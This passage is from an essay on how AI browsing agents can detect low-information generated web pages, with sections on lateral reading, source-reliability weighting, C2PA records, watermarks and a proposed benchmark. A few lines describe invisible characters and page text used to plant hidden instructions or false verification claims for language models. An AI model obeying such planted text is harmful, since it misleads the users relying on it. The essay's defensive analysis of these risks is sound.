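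*Copied passages* distort the score more. A model given a passage predicts a repetition of it almost perfectly. If a sentence takes 4 bits per word to encode given the title and 0.2 given the paper, a verbatim copy gains 3.8 bits per word, far more than a careful critique in someone's own words. OpenTrain AI's page reproduces the full abstract, so with only the title as metadata it would score well on a paper its generator never opened. Adding the abstract to $M$ removes that advantage. For scraped text of unknown origin, the researcher can delete long runs of words that also appear in the subject and score the rest. The copied text may still be useful to someone who hasn't read it, but it isn't evidence that the page's author examined anything beyond it.

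A well-known subject causes a different error. If the scoring model memorised the paper in training, it already predicts "44 queries" from the title, so the measured gain is too low.

The formula is more useful for judging a site than a single page, because anyone who can calculate the gain for a page already has its subject and doesn't need the page. A researcher could score 50 of a site's pages whose subjects are open to everyone, such as free papers or videos with transcripts, and apply the result to pages from the same template whose subjects are not.

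### Checklists and lateral reading

Advice to human readers on judging a site comes in two main forms. One is a *checklist* of page features to examine, such as the CRAAP test, which covers currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. The other is *lateral reading*, which means leaving the page after a quick look and searching for what others have written about its publisher and claims.

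The best-known evidence for lateral reading is *Lateral Reading* (2017), in which Wineburg and McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford students evaluate live websites. In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, and the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. In another, they judged an article on a minimum-wage site that a public relations firm ran on behalf of the restaurant and hotel industries. In the last, they had to find out who had paid for a lawsuit.

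| Measure | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the breakaway group's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Judging the minimum-wage site (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Finding the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Finding and verifying who paid for the lawsuit (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The fact-checkers left the breakaway group's page after 32 seconds on average. One left after eight seconds, read about the group on Wikipedia and returned to the article knowing what to look for. The historians stayed longer and weighed the kinds of things a checklist covers. Seven of the ten commented on the list of references. Among the students, 60% judged the breakaway group's site the more reliable of the two, often because of its layout, logo or abstract.

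Wineburg and McGrew conclude that checklists direct readers to the features that are easiest to fake. This problem is worse for generated pages, because a template can add a date, an author, a contact address and a bibliography with no extra effort. Even the author can be invented, as on the sites He and Govindan traced.

The study was small, though, and fact-checkers differ from students in many ways besides how they use browser tabs. Two of the historians read as the fact-checkers did. Wineburg and McGrew also picked sites that concealed their agendas, so evaluating them depended mostly on finding out who ran them. A metadata-only page may come from a publisher with no hidden agenda, so checking the publisher may not expose it.

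Teaching experiments give better evidence that lateral reading itself helps. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, compared 136 students who learned lateral reading in a civics course with 94 who followed the usual syllabus under the same instructors. The first group became more likely to read laterally and reach the right verdict. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* reports a similar gain from a trial that randomised classrooms across an urban school district. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, lateral reading predicted accuracy especially when participants had little information about the source. However, the intervention was a pop-up they could ignore, so its link to the technique is indirect.

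Searching online can also make people more likely to believe a false article. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to judge recent news articles and encouraged some of them to search online first. Among people who saw false or misleading articles, the encouragement raised the share who rated them true by 5.7 percentage points. In a second experiment, people judged the same article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly rated it false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while 5.8% of those who had believed it changed to false. The effect was about the same size when people searched three to six months after publication.

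Aslett and colleagues found the effect concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality results. They connect it to *data voids*, topics on which a search engine has little reliable material to return. Publishers of false stories copy one another's text and repeat distinctive phrases, so a reader who searches for those phrases finds more false stories. The experiments encouraged people to search but didn't teach them what to search for, so they are weaker evidence against lateral reading than they seem. The fact-checkers looked up the organisation, skipped its own pages in the results and chose carefully which others to open.

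A small guesthouse is a data void too. If an agent searches for its name plus "step-free entrance", it will find pages that contain those words, many of them perhaps from the same sort of generator. The agent would do better to search for the site's publisher and for whoever keeps a record of the entrance. The course that Brodsky and colleagues evaluated taught a step called "find the original". This part of lateral reading matters most for metadata-only pages, because learning that a respectable company owns a travel site doesn't establish that anyone from the company visited the guesthouse.

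Programs that try to do this work for readers still leave out most of what a careful person would find. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) describes a 2025 competition in which systems wrote 250-word reports to help readers decide whether to trust a news article. For each of 30 articles, human assessors researched the publisher, the author and the main claims, then listed about 18 points a reader should know. The average report fully covered 5.0% of those points, partly covered another 7.8% and contradicted only 0.8%. These figures exaggerate how poorly the systems did, because 250 words can't hold 18 points and the systems had to work from a fixed collection that may have lacked some answers, but the reports' main fault was still omission rather than error.

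### Ratings of sites, and models that rate them

An agent could skip the search and look the site up in a list such as Media Bias/Fact Check's or NewsGuard's, which covers about 10,000 news and media domains. Human rating is careful but slow, and the lists largely leave out blogs, forums and shops, so an agent looking for a guesthouse will rarely find a relevant site on either.

*Evaluating Credibility on the Web* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CredBot, a browser extension that uses the small language model GPT-4o-mini to rate any site's credibility as high, medium or low. CredBot reads the site's home page, picks five statements from it and searches the web for each before giving a rating. The researchers compared its ratings with Media Bias/Fact Check's on 45 sites.

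| Type of site | Agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check |
|---|---|
| Pro-science | 100% |
| Conspiracy or pseudoscience | 100% |
| Fake news | 83% |
| Left-leaning | 76% |
| Right-leaning | 70% |
| Centre | 55% |
| Impostor (poses as a genuine news outlet) | 50% |

With only 45 sites in seven groups, a single site can change a percentage substantially, and newer models may do better. But one of the failures shows a flaw that a stronger model could share. CredBot rated the site Dartmouth Times as highly credible because the site's reports on topics such as local petrol prices were factual and referred to credible sources. Media Bias/Fact Check rates the site low because an algorithm produces most of its content. CredBot checked whether statements were true, and a generator that sticks to safe or borrowed facts will pass that test however little information it had.

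*RAGCap-Bench* tests newer models on a related skill. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned the logs of search agents into 255 multiple-choice questions about the steps in the agents' work. Some ask the model to pick out the less credible sources from a set of search results, and the model scores only if it names exactly the right ones.

| Model | Picks out exactly the less credible sources | Declines to answer from useless results |
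|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 97% |

No model scored above 40% at picking out weak sources. The scores imply only 20 such questions, so GPT-5.5 got seven right and Qwen3-32B led it by one question. Lin and colleagues had also discarded 70–85% of their draft questions because every model they tried gave the same answer, which left the hard ones. With partial credit, GPT-5.5 scored 84%. They concluded from the models' reasoning that models tend to focus on a page's content and neglect its source.

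GPT-4o almost always declined to answer when the results were useless, but it rarely identified the weak sources among them. Declining is enough when an agent finds only vague pages about a guesthouse, but an agent that finds a confident generated FAQ also has to recognize that the source is weak. Prompts with examples of common mistakes raised the models' overall scores, so some of the weakness comes from how developers instruct them.

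Even a perfect site rating fails to expose filler on a site that earned its reputation in other ways. Suppose a travel magazine publishes 2,000 reviews by staff who stayed at the hotels, then adds 50,000 generated hotel pages. An expert who reads a sample of the reviews will rate the magazine highly, even though 96% of its pages are generated. A single page can also mix the two kinds of content, as on Physics Forums. An agent should therefore attach reputation to the smallest unit it can identify, such as an author, section or template, and treat the site's overall rating as a starting point.

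### Weighting sources by their record

A retrieval system can build reliability into its ranking so that the agent doesn't have to judge each page itself. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) evaluates a very simple method, which multiplies each document's similarity to the query by a reliability score for its source. A filler page with a similarity of 0.9 from a source with a reliability of 0.5 scores 0.45, so it ranks below a first-hand page with a similarity of 0.7 from a source with a reliability of 0.9, which scores 0.63. The system still needs a way to obtain the reliability scores.

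Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate them by comparing sources with one another. Their system first puts a set of test questions to every source separately, and a language model answers each question from that source's documents alone. A filter replaces answers that the documents don't support with "I don't know". All sources start with equal weight. The system then takes a weighted vote on each question and gives each source $i$ a reliability of

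$$\hat{w}_i = \frac{\text{answers from source } i \text{ that match the vote}}{\text{questions that source } i \text{ answers}}$$

It turns this into a new weight, $v_i = N\hat{w}_i - 1$, where $N$ is the number of sources, and repeats the vote until the weights settle. With nine sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1, while a reliability of 0.1 gives −0.1, which effectively ignores the source.

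In the harshest test, good sources were right 90% of the time and bad sources 10%. The table shows the percentage of general-knowledge questions that Llama 3 8B, a small model, answered correctly using nine sources.

| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Equal votes | Estimated reliability | Known reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
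| 5 | 40.9 | 55.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

The estimates worked almost as well as knowing the true reliabilities, even with seven bad sources. That is surprising for a method based on voting, but it worked because Hwang and colleagues had each bad source pick its false answer at random from nine options. If all the sources answer a question, the right answer gets 2.5 votes on average and each wrong answer only 0.7, so the good sources stand out by agreeing with each other.

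Generators that work from the same title don't scatter their errors like this. If the seven bad sources all gave the same default answer whenever they were wrong, that answer would get 6.3 votes and the correct one 2.5. The system would then give high weights to the bad sources and low weights to the good ones. The researchers built every source independently, so their results can't show how well the method works when sources copy each other or share defaults.

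Consulting every source is expensive. With 1,000 sources, each question took about 627,000 tokens and cost 9.6 cents with GPT-4o-mini. When the system consulted the most reliable sources first and stopped after finding four with something relevant, the cost fell to less than a tenth of a cent, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. The reliability estimates also need sources with a track record. The method correctly judged 95% and 93% of two politicians' claims, helped by plentiful public information about them, but only 80% of claims from a social media account that shared breaking news, which fewer other sources had covered. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics with few references. A new site about guesthouses would have no track record.

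### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when the sources are independent, but telling an agent to require independent sources isn't enough, as Chen and colleagues found with their warning prompt. Matching text catches verbatim copies but misses rewritten ones, which shared mistakes can reveal. Two independent sources will often agree when they are right, because there is only one truth to report, but they have little reason to make the same mistake. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method for combining conflicting databases based on this principle.

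To see how strong the signal is, suppose two sites list check-in times for the same hotels, each is right 80% of the time, and there are ten equally likely wrong times. The table compares the results when the sites work independently and when one copies everything from the other.

| What the sites share | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
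| The right time | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| The same wrong time | 0.004 | 0.2 | 50 |

One shared mistake is therefore about as much evidence of copying as 18 shared correct answers.

This check would often flag separate generators that had copied nothing, because they make the same default errors. If two generators gave the same wrong time in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, the rate of agreement Kim and colleagues found on one leaderboard, the true ratio for a shared mistake would be about 8 rather than 50. A system that assumed 50 would be too quick to conclude that one site had copied the other. Even when that conclusion was wrong, the system would be right not to count the pages as independent. This is an advantage over text matching, which finds nothing to remove when generators agree without copying.

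The method requires many comparisons and knowledge of which answers are wrong. An agent booking one hotel has neither. A search company that indexes thousands of hotels could run the comparisons in advance and tell agents which sites tend to be wrong about the same things.

### Which check to try first

If the primary source is one click away, the agent should open it and skip everything else. Reading a paper's methods section costs less than investigating a page that summarises it. The other checks are for cases where the primary source is hard to reach, or where the agent has too many pages to follow up each one. From cheapest to dearest, a sensible order is:

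1. *Try a neighbour's name and look for a detail that could be wrong.* This takes one short model call and no new pages. If every sentence would fit the guesthouse next door, the agent can drop the page.
2. *Follow the page's own references.* One fetch shows whether a link leads to a record, to another summary or nowhere. A phrase such as "according to the hotel" is no substitute for the link. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), 31.9% of chatbot answers in saved conversations appealed to research, experts or some other authority, and 1.3% contained a web address.
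3. *Look up the publisher.* This takes a search or two, unless a signed record already identifies who published the page, and the agent can reuse the result for every page from the same site.
4. *Generate imitations from the metadata.* Ten short pages cost more than a search, but they show which claims are defaults.
5. *Confirm one unlikely detail.* The agent needs some view of the subject for this, such as photographs or an abstract.
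6. *Open or contact the primary source.* This may mean buying a paper, watching an hour of video or phoning a hotel.

Only the last step can settle the question, and only if the agent picks a source that records the fact it needs. One of the historians whom Wineburg and McGrew observed spent nearly three minutes of a five-minute task on the original court filing in the lawsuit. The filing was a primary source for the plaintiffs' arguments, but it didn't mention the man who had paid their legal fees. A hotel's brochure may also leave out its steps, and a hotel that wants the booking may say it has no steps when it has one. In the phone call, asking how many centimetres high the doorstep is gets more information than asking whether the entrance is accessible, because it is harder to answer loosely.

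## Do labels and provenance records solve the problem?

Existing labels don't solve the problem. Most identify who or what wrote a text, but an agent needs to know what source material the writer had. Many labels would also be lost before the text reached the agent. However, one current standard could hold a list of the inputs a generator received, which would be much more useful.

| Signal | What it can establish | Covers web text? | After copying or editing | After text extraction |
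|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record (C2PA) | Who signed the content, and that nobody has changed it since | Yes, since 2026 | A full copy may keep it; an edit breaks it | Usually lost, unless the tool checks it first |
| Watermark (SynthID) | That the wording fits one developer's secret key | Only text from models that apply it | Survives exact copying; paraphrase usually removes it | Still there, but the agent needs a detector |
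| IPTC source code | That someone declared the content machine-made | Only inside another record or page markup | Depends on what holds it | Depends on what holds it |
| Google Merchant Center fields | That a shop declared a title or description machine-written | Only product data sent to Google | Not part of the copied text | Not part of the page's visible text |
| Author and source markup | Which names the publisher chose to give | Yes | Lost when someone copies the visible text | Often lost |

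### Signed records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed records called Content Credentials. Software that creates or edits a file adds statements about it, such as which model generated it and when. The software also computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and signs the statements and the hash with a private key. Anyone can then check who signed the record and whether the content still matches it.

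In version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA (2026) bases trust on the signer's identity and does not judge whether the recorded information is "good" or "bad". A valid signature on a page about a guesthouse would therefore show that a particular travel company signed it and that the text is intact, but the page could still describe an entrance with six steps as step-free.

The C2PA standard was slow to cover text. Its 2025 guidance for developers still gave text as an example of a format that can't hold an embedded record. Version 2.3 added support for plain text in January 2026. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes the three methods defined in version 2.4. A web page can hold the record, or a link to it, in the head of its HTML, which visitors don't see. Source code and similar files can hold it in a comment,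 and plain text can hold it as a string of invisible characters at the end.

A tool that extracts only a page's visible text discards the head and the record in it. Encypher, which helped write the text specification and sells signing services, says the invisible characters survive copying and pasting. But copying one paragraph from the middle leaves them behind, and correcting a spelling mistake breaks the match with the hash. A hash is meant to detect such changes, but this means the record can't be used to verify an edited copy.

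The invisible characters are also controversial. They are *variation selectors*, which normally change the appearance of the character before them, and the method uses one for each byte of the record. A 5,000-byte record would add as many characters as about 800 words of English. Constable and Hadley (2026) pointed out in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that this use of the characters breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard for encoding text. In January 2026, the committee in charge of Unicode discussed the method's fragility and security and recommended formal contact with C2PA (Unicode Consortium, *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186*, 2026).

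*Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, March 2026) proposed that software should display such characters as missing symbols for security, because invisible text can carry hidden instructions to a language model. An agent's developer has the same reason to strip invisible characters from every page, but doing so would also delete the signed record. To avoid this, the developer can have the fetching tool check the record before stripping the characters.

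C2PA (2026) reported in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of its standard. That figure counts organisations and covers images and video as well as text, so it doesn't measure how many web pages carry a provenance record.

### Watermarks in the wording

A statistical watermark is embedded in the choice of words, so it needs no extra characters. Google's SynthID uses a secret key and the few preceding words to give each candidate for the next word a score that looks random. The generator draws several candidates from the model's usual distribution and favours those with high scores. Someone with the key can later recompute the scores and check whether they are higher than expected by chance.

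In a simplified version, each score is 0 or 1, and ordinary text averages 0.5. For a text of $n$ words with an average score of $\bar g$, the strength of the evidence is

$$z = 2\sqrt{n}\,(\bar g - 0.5)$$

Ordinary text exceeds a $z$ of 2.33 only 1% of the time. If the scores on a 400-word page average 0.6, its $z$ is 4.0, and the detector flags it. If an editor then replaces one word in five, and each score depends on a word and the four before it, only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the scores stay intact. The average falls to about 0.533 and $z$ to 1.3, so the detector misses the page. Short answers and predictable sentences are also hard to mark, because the generator has few words to choose between.

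Tests in 2026 found that rewriting a text often removes its SynthID watermark, but their detection rates for unaltered text differed widely. *SAMark* (2026), which proposes a rival watermark, reports that SynthID was detectable in 99–100% of unaltered texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, but in only about a quarter to a half of them after rewriting. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested a version of SynthID from the research toolkit MarkLLM and detected the watermark in only about 20% of unaltered texts. Paraphrasing removed it from 58 of the 59 texts in which it had been detectable. The false-positive rate was 5.4%, and the wrongly flagged texts included a standard typing-test sentence.

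The gap between 99% and 20% probably comes from differences in settings, text length and the cut-off for a positive result. Neither figure shows how well Google's own detector performs. Results for paraphrased text are more consistent. *VOW* (2026) tested several watermarks, and none stayed reliably detectable after paraphrasing, including paraphrasing by the recent model GPT-5.6 Luna.

Many browsing tools have a second model summarize a page for the agent, which probably removes any watermark even though nobody is trying to remove it. To detect the watermark, the fetching tool would have to check the original page, and it would need access to a detector for each developer's key. Even then, a positive result would show only that the wording is consistent with that key. The model could have written the text from a guest's detailed notes or from the guesthouse's name alone.

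### Declarations by publishers

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news media, maintains a list of codes for how content was made. The best known is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", for the output of a trained model. Other codes cover human edits and mixtures of human and machine work. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how to put these codes in a signed record. A record can also limit a code to certain paragraphs, which would suit mixed pages like the ones on Physics Forums.

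The definition of "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" comes close to describing inputs, because it excludes content made directly from existing media. But a hotel's name isn't media, and presumably neither is a ticked box in the hotel's database, so a page made from the name could carry the same code as a page made from the ticked box. A page that a simple template filled in from a title wouldn't qualify for the code, because a simple template isn't a trained model.

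Google Merchant Center, which collects product data from shops, uses a version of the same code. Since April 2024, Google has required merchants to disclose AI-written text in this data, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *2024 Google Merchant Center Product Data Specification Updates* (2024). Google's *AI-generated content* tells merchants to put AI-written titles and descriptions in separate fields marked "trained_algorithmic_media".

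Two of Google's rules make these fields a poor guide for anyone else. If a merchant leaves the source type blank, Google applies a default that means "not created using generative AI", according to its *Product data specification*. If a merchant supplies both an ordinary title and a labelled one, Google uses only the ordinary one (Google's *Title [title] and structured title [structured_title]*), so the label is lost. Even a correct label could mislead an agent, since a shop that has the product in its warehouse may only have asked a model to tidy up an accurate description.

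Page markup can name an author, a publisher or the work a page draws on. The work is the most relevant of these because it at least points towards a source. But ordinary markup is unsigned, and a template can fill in any name, as happened on the sites with a single invented author. An agent can use the markup as a lead and open the source it names.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has two rules that affect machine-written text. Companies that provide AI systems must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Those who use such systems to publish text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that a machine generated or manipulated the text.

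Both rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The grace period has only just ended, and the detection rates above date from before then.

The European Commission published a code of practice on 10 June 2026. It is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged the code adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. Plain text was disputed during drafting, and Constable and Hadley wrote in January that Microsoft, at least, would argue for leaving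 plain text out of enforcement.

The disclosure rule exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control, if a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. This is reasonable for a law about who answers for a text, but an editor who has never visited a guesthouse can review a page about it, correct the grammar and take responsibility, and the publisher then needn't disclose anything. Many hotel and product pages probably fall outside the rule anyway, because they don't concern matters of public interest.

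China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, are broader in this respect. They require AI services to add a visible notice to generated text and a hidden label to file metadata. The hidden label includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Platforms must check for this label and tell readers whether a post is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being so. A user can ask for text without the visible notice but then becomes responsible for labelling it, and the provider must keep a log for at least six months.

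The hidden label stays with the file, so it is lost when someone pastes the text into a web page. The rules in both jurisdictions cover the use of AI, so a publisher can fully comply without disclosing that the generator had only a title to work from.

### What a missing label proves

Few publishers seem to label their text voluntarily. Allaham and Diakopoulos found no disclosure on any of the 200 flagged pages they checked, so the share of such pages with a disclosure is probably below 1.5%. They looked for visible statements, so they could have missed pages with only a hidden mark. They also did the work before the EU's rules had taken full effect.

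If 24% of pages contain machine-written text, as Visokay and colleagues estimate, and 1.5% of those have a label, then an unlabelled page has a 23.7% chance of containing such text, so the agent learns almost nothing from a missing label. If half of the pages with machine-written text had labels, the chance would fall to 13.6%, and if 90% did, it would fall to 3.1%. These figures assume that nobody labels human writing as machine-written.

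So an agent shouldn't follow Google's default of treating a missing label as a declaration that a person wrote the page. If labelling became nearly universal, a missing label would be good evidence of human authorship, but it still wouldn't show that the writer had seen the guesthouse.

### What a perfect label would be worth

Suppose every machine-written page had an accurate label. Authorship and access are separate properties, but they may be correlated, so the label could still help. Take 100 pages about guesthouses, 25 of them first-hand, as in the earlier hotel example, with this invented split:

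| | First-hand | Metadata-only | Chance of being first-hand | Belief in a step-free entrance after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as machine-written | 10 | 60 | 14% | 0.64 |
| No label, so human-written | 15 | 15 | 50% | 0.74 |
| All pages, if there were no labels | 25 | 75 | 25% | 0.66 |

The label moves the agent's belief in the right direction, but neither 0.64 nor 0.74 reaches 0.833, the level at which booking immediately was worthwhile. Knowing what the writer had access to would move the belief to 0.93 or 0.60.

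The label's small benefit also depends on first-hand authors continuing to write without AI. Suppose the 15 people who visited the guesthouses start using a model to polish their reports, and their pages get the label too. Now 25 of the 85 labelled pages are first-hand, and none of the 15 unlabelled ones are. A yes on a labelled page justifies a belief of 0.68, while a yes on an unlabelled page leaves the agent at 0.60, so an agent that preferred unlabelled pages would be choosing the less informative ones.

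The example is extreme, but the trend is plausible. Gandon quoted an Ahrefs count in which most new pages already mix human and AI text. A label for any use of AI would apply to all of those mixed pages.

### A record of the generator's inputs

A better record would list what the generator received. C2PA's standard already allows a signed record to include entries marked "inputTo" for anything that went into a model, such as a prompt, a reference image or a settings file. C2PA calls the full set a generation recipe. If an input has no signed record of its own, the checking software marks its provenance as unknown and accepts the rest.

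For web pages, the recipe would also need a machine-readable list of the facts supplied, along with the origin of each fact. The proposal below shows how two pages about the same guesthouse would differ.

| Field | Page written from the name | Page written from the hotel's data |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sea View Guesthouse, with its address | Sea View Guesthouse, with its address |
| Facts supplied | Name, address, star rating | Name, address, star rating, step-free entrance |
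| Origin of the entrance fact | None | Hotel staff, 3 March 2026 |
| Text covered | The whole FAQ | The paragraph on accessibility |
| Hash of the inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Signer | Travel site | Booking platform |

Both pages might contain the sentence "Yes, the entrance is step-free". On the first, the record shows that the generator had no information about the entrance, so the agent should keep its probability that the entrance is step-free at 0.60. On the second, the sentence came from the hotel's staff, and if they are as accurate as a guest who visited, the agent can raise that probability to 0.93. The record would also keep the agent from wrongly rejecting the second page because of its style.

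The same format would work for a paper ("abstract only" or "full text") or a video ("title and tags" or "transcript"). A human author could also fill it in, for example with the date of a visit. If a generator searched the web, the record would list the pages it read, and the agent could check whether any of them was a first-hand account.

The publisher wouldn't have to reveal the whole prompt, which C2PA warns may contain personal data. It could publish the names of the fields and a hash of their contents, then show the contents to an auditor, who could confirm that they match the hash. A record of inputs can't cover what a model memorised in training, so it would sometimes understate the information available to the generator.

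The fetching tool should check the signature and pass the result to the agent separately from the page's text. Otherwise a page could include the sentence "This page has a verified record of inputs", and a language model might treat the claim as true. Keeping the result separate would also stop a summarising model from leaving it out.

### Who could falsify the record

A dishonest publisher could list a visit that never happened or a database field it never had. Its signature would be valid, because a signature protects a statement from later changes but doesn't make it true.

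The company that runs the model could sign the list instead, since it receives the prompt. The publisher then couldn't claim to have supplied more than it did, but it could still put an invented fact in the prompt, such as "staff confirm that the entrance is step-free". To prevent that, the hotel would have to sign its own data before the publisher used it. The hotel could still lie or make a mistake, as any primary source could. Publishers who run an open-weight model on their own computers have no outside company to sign the list for them.

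How much falsification an agent can accept in provenance records depends on the decision it faces. In the example of 100 pages, suppose that 20 of the 25 first-hand pages have a record that lists the entrance among the facts supplied. If 5% of the 75 metadata-only pages falsely list it too, a page with such a record has an 84% chance of being first-hand, and a yes raises the agent's belief to 0.86, which is high enough to book at once. If 20% falsely list it, the belief reaches only 0.76, and the agent should phone first. Booking at once and phoning first are equally good when about 8% falsely list it.

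A provenance record is more trustworthy when it lists weak inputs than when it lists strong ones, because a publisher gains little by falsely declaring that its generator saw only a title. An agent could accept such a declaration without much checking and focus on verifying records that list access to the content itself.

Audits could limit false claims. If a page's record lists a paper's full text, an auditor could use the earlier formula to test whether the page depends on anything beyond the abstract. The signature then helps by linking all of a signer's false records. A publisher that can cheaply open a new site under a new name has less to lose, so agents should place little trust in a signer with no history.

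### Why honest publishers might adopt it

An inputs record would let a publisher who pays for visits stand out from much cheaper generated pages, but only if agents or search engines reward it. Otherwise, keeping the record just adds to the publisher's costs.

Booking platforms and manufacturers could adopt provenance records most easily. They already store each fact in a database, often with the date and the name of whoever entered it, so a template could output the record along with the sentence. A platform would also benefit if agents stopped mistaking its sentences for filler, but it might hesitate to publish records that show how old some of its data are.

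Some publishers of low-information pages might also disclose their inputs. OpenTrain AI already does so in words, with a caveat about its source material. Such a note is very easy to add and gives the publisher some protection when a reader complains about an error. A content farm has no such reason to disclose its inputs and would probably leave the record out.

As more first-hand publishers adopt the record, its absence becomes more informative. If 10% of first-hand pages have one and no metadata-only pages do, a page without a record still has a 23% chance of being first-hand, barely below the original 25%. At 80% adoption, the chance falls to 6%. The remaining first-hand pages would probably include many by individual guests, whose blogging software may never support records. An agent that required a record would reject all of these pages, even when one is the only page by someone who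 has used the guesthouse's front door.

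## How can an agent's skepticism be tested?

A test of skepticism should measure whether an agent changes its behaviour after reading an informative page but not after reading an empty one. An *empty page* adds no information about the question beyond its title, even if it states a definite answer. A researcher can make such pages by inventing a hotel, having a model write a page from the hotel's name, and only then tossing a coin to decide whether the hotel has a step-free entrance. No published benchmark for browsing agents seems to do this, though some come close.

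### Why accuracy and caution are poor scores

Suppose an agent reads an empty page that says "yes" and books the hotel. If a coin toss decides the truth, the booking is right half the time. An agent that ignores the page and declines to book is also right half the time. Accuracy on empty pages is therefore about 50% for every agent, however gullible.

Similar accuracy scores can also hide opposite faults. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare two models on When2Call, a benchmark about when to use a tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

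Testing an agent on the same task with and without the evidence reveals more than its answer accuracy alone. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B's answer accuracy was 54.8%, but that it both answered correctly with the evidence and withheld an answer without it in only 17.4% of matched pairs.

A good test of skepticism needs pages that the agent should act on as well as pages that it should disregard. If all the pages were bad, an agent that refused everything would get full marks, even if it would also refuse every sound page.

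### What existing tests leave out

Most benchmarks for web agents check whether an answer is right and whether a cited page supports it. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) does this carefully, with 130 long search tasks and a program to mark each one. When the researchers rechecked 720 of the programs' judgments, they found only seven errors. But the benchmark doesn't assess the credibility of sources and assumes cited pages are truthful, so an agent that accurately quoted a page generated only from metadata would get full credit. In one case, an agent gave the year as 2016 and cited two pages, one of which gave 2017. The benchmark accepted the answer because its rules require only one supporting page.

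*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) also checks whether agents visited relevant websites. These checks make up 7% of its 2,716 marking steps. A visit shows that the agent opened a page, but not that it considered how the page's author could know the answer.

Other benchmarks test agents with harmful or false sources rather than empty ones. *SafeSearch* (2025) covers risks such as biased product promotion and injected instructions, and Shah and Ozgur planted articles that always contradicted the truth.

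Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) come closest to an empty-page condition in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*. They gave four open-weight models hard questions with passages that were probably on topic but didn't contain the answer, and that were about as long as the passages that did. Nemotron declined to answer in 0.6% of these cases, compared with 31.9% for gpt-oss, 41.8% for Qwen3.5 and 57.8% for Gemma. In most runs, the prompt also contained a wrong answer the model had given earlier, so the passages were not the only influence.

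In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) told three small models to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information to answer a question. The models answered no more than 3% of the questions when the answer was missing from the passages, but 41.6% when one passage contained a wrong answer. In 63% of those answers, they repeated the planted error.

These results suggest that an agent's skepticism depends heavily on whether an empty page offers an answer. An agent may hold back when a page says "Accessibility can vary" but repeat a claim like "Yes, the entrance is step-free." A test should include both kinds of page. The definite answers should be right half the time, because a generator's guesses are not always wrong, as Setiawan's altered passages were.

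*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) lists several other tests of insufficient evidence, but most of them supply the passages directly. A browsing agent also has to decide what to open and when to stop looking.

### Building the test

The proposed test below again uses hotels. It needs a small set of web pages that the researcher controls, a search tool that covers only those pages, and a booking tool.

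1. *Invent 200 hotels.* Give each a name, an address in an invented region and a star rating. Tell the agent that half of the region's hotels have step-free entrances.
2. *Write the empty pages.* Give a model only those details and ask for a page about the hotel with a section on access. For the main test, keep pages that say "yes".
3. *Toss a coin for each hotel.* Heads means the entrance is step-free. The pages already exist, so they can't contain information about the result. Choosing only pages that say "yes" doesn't change this.
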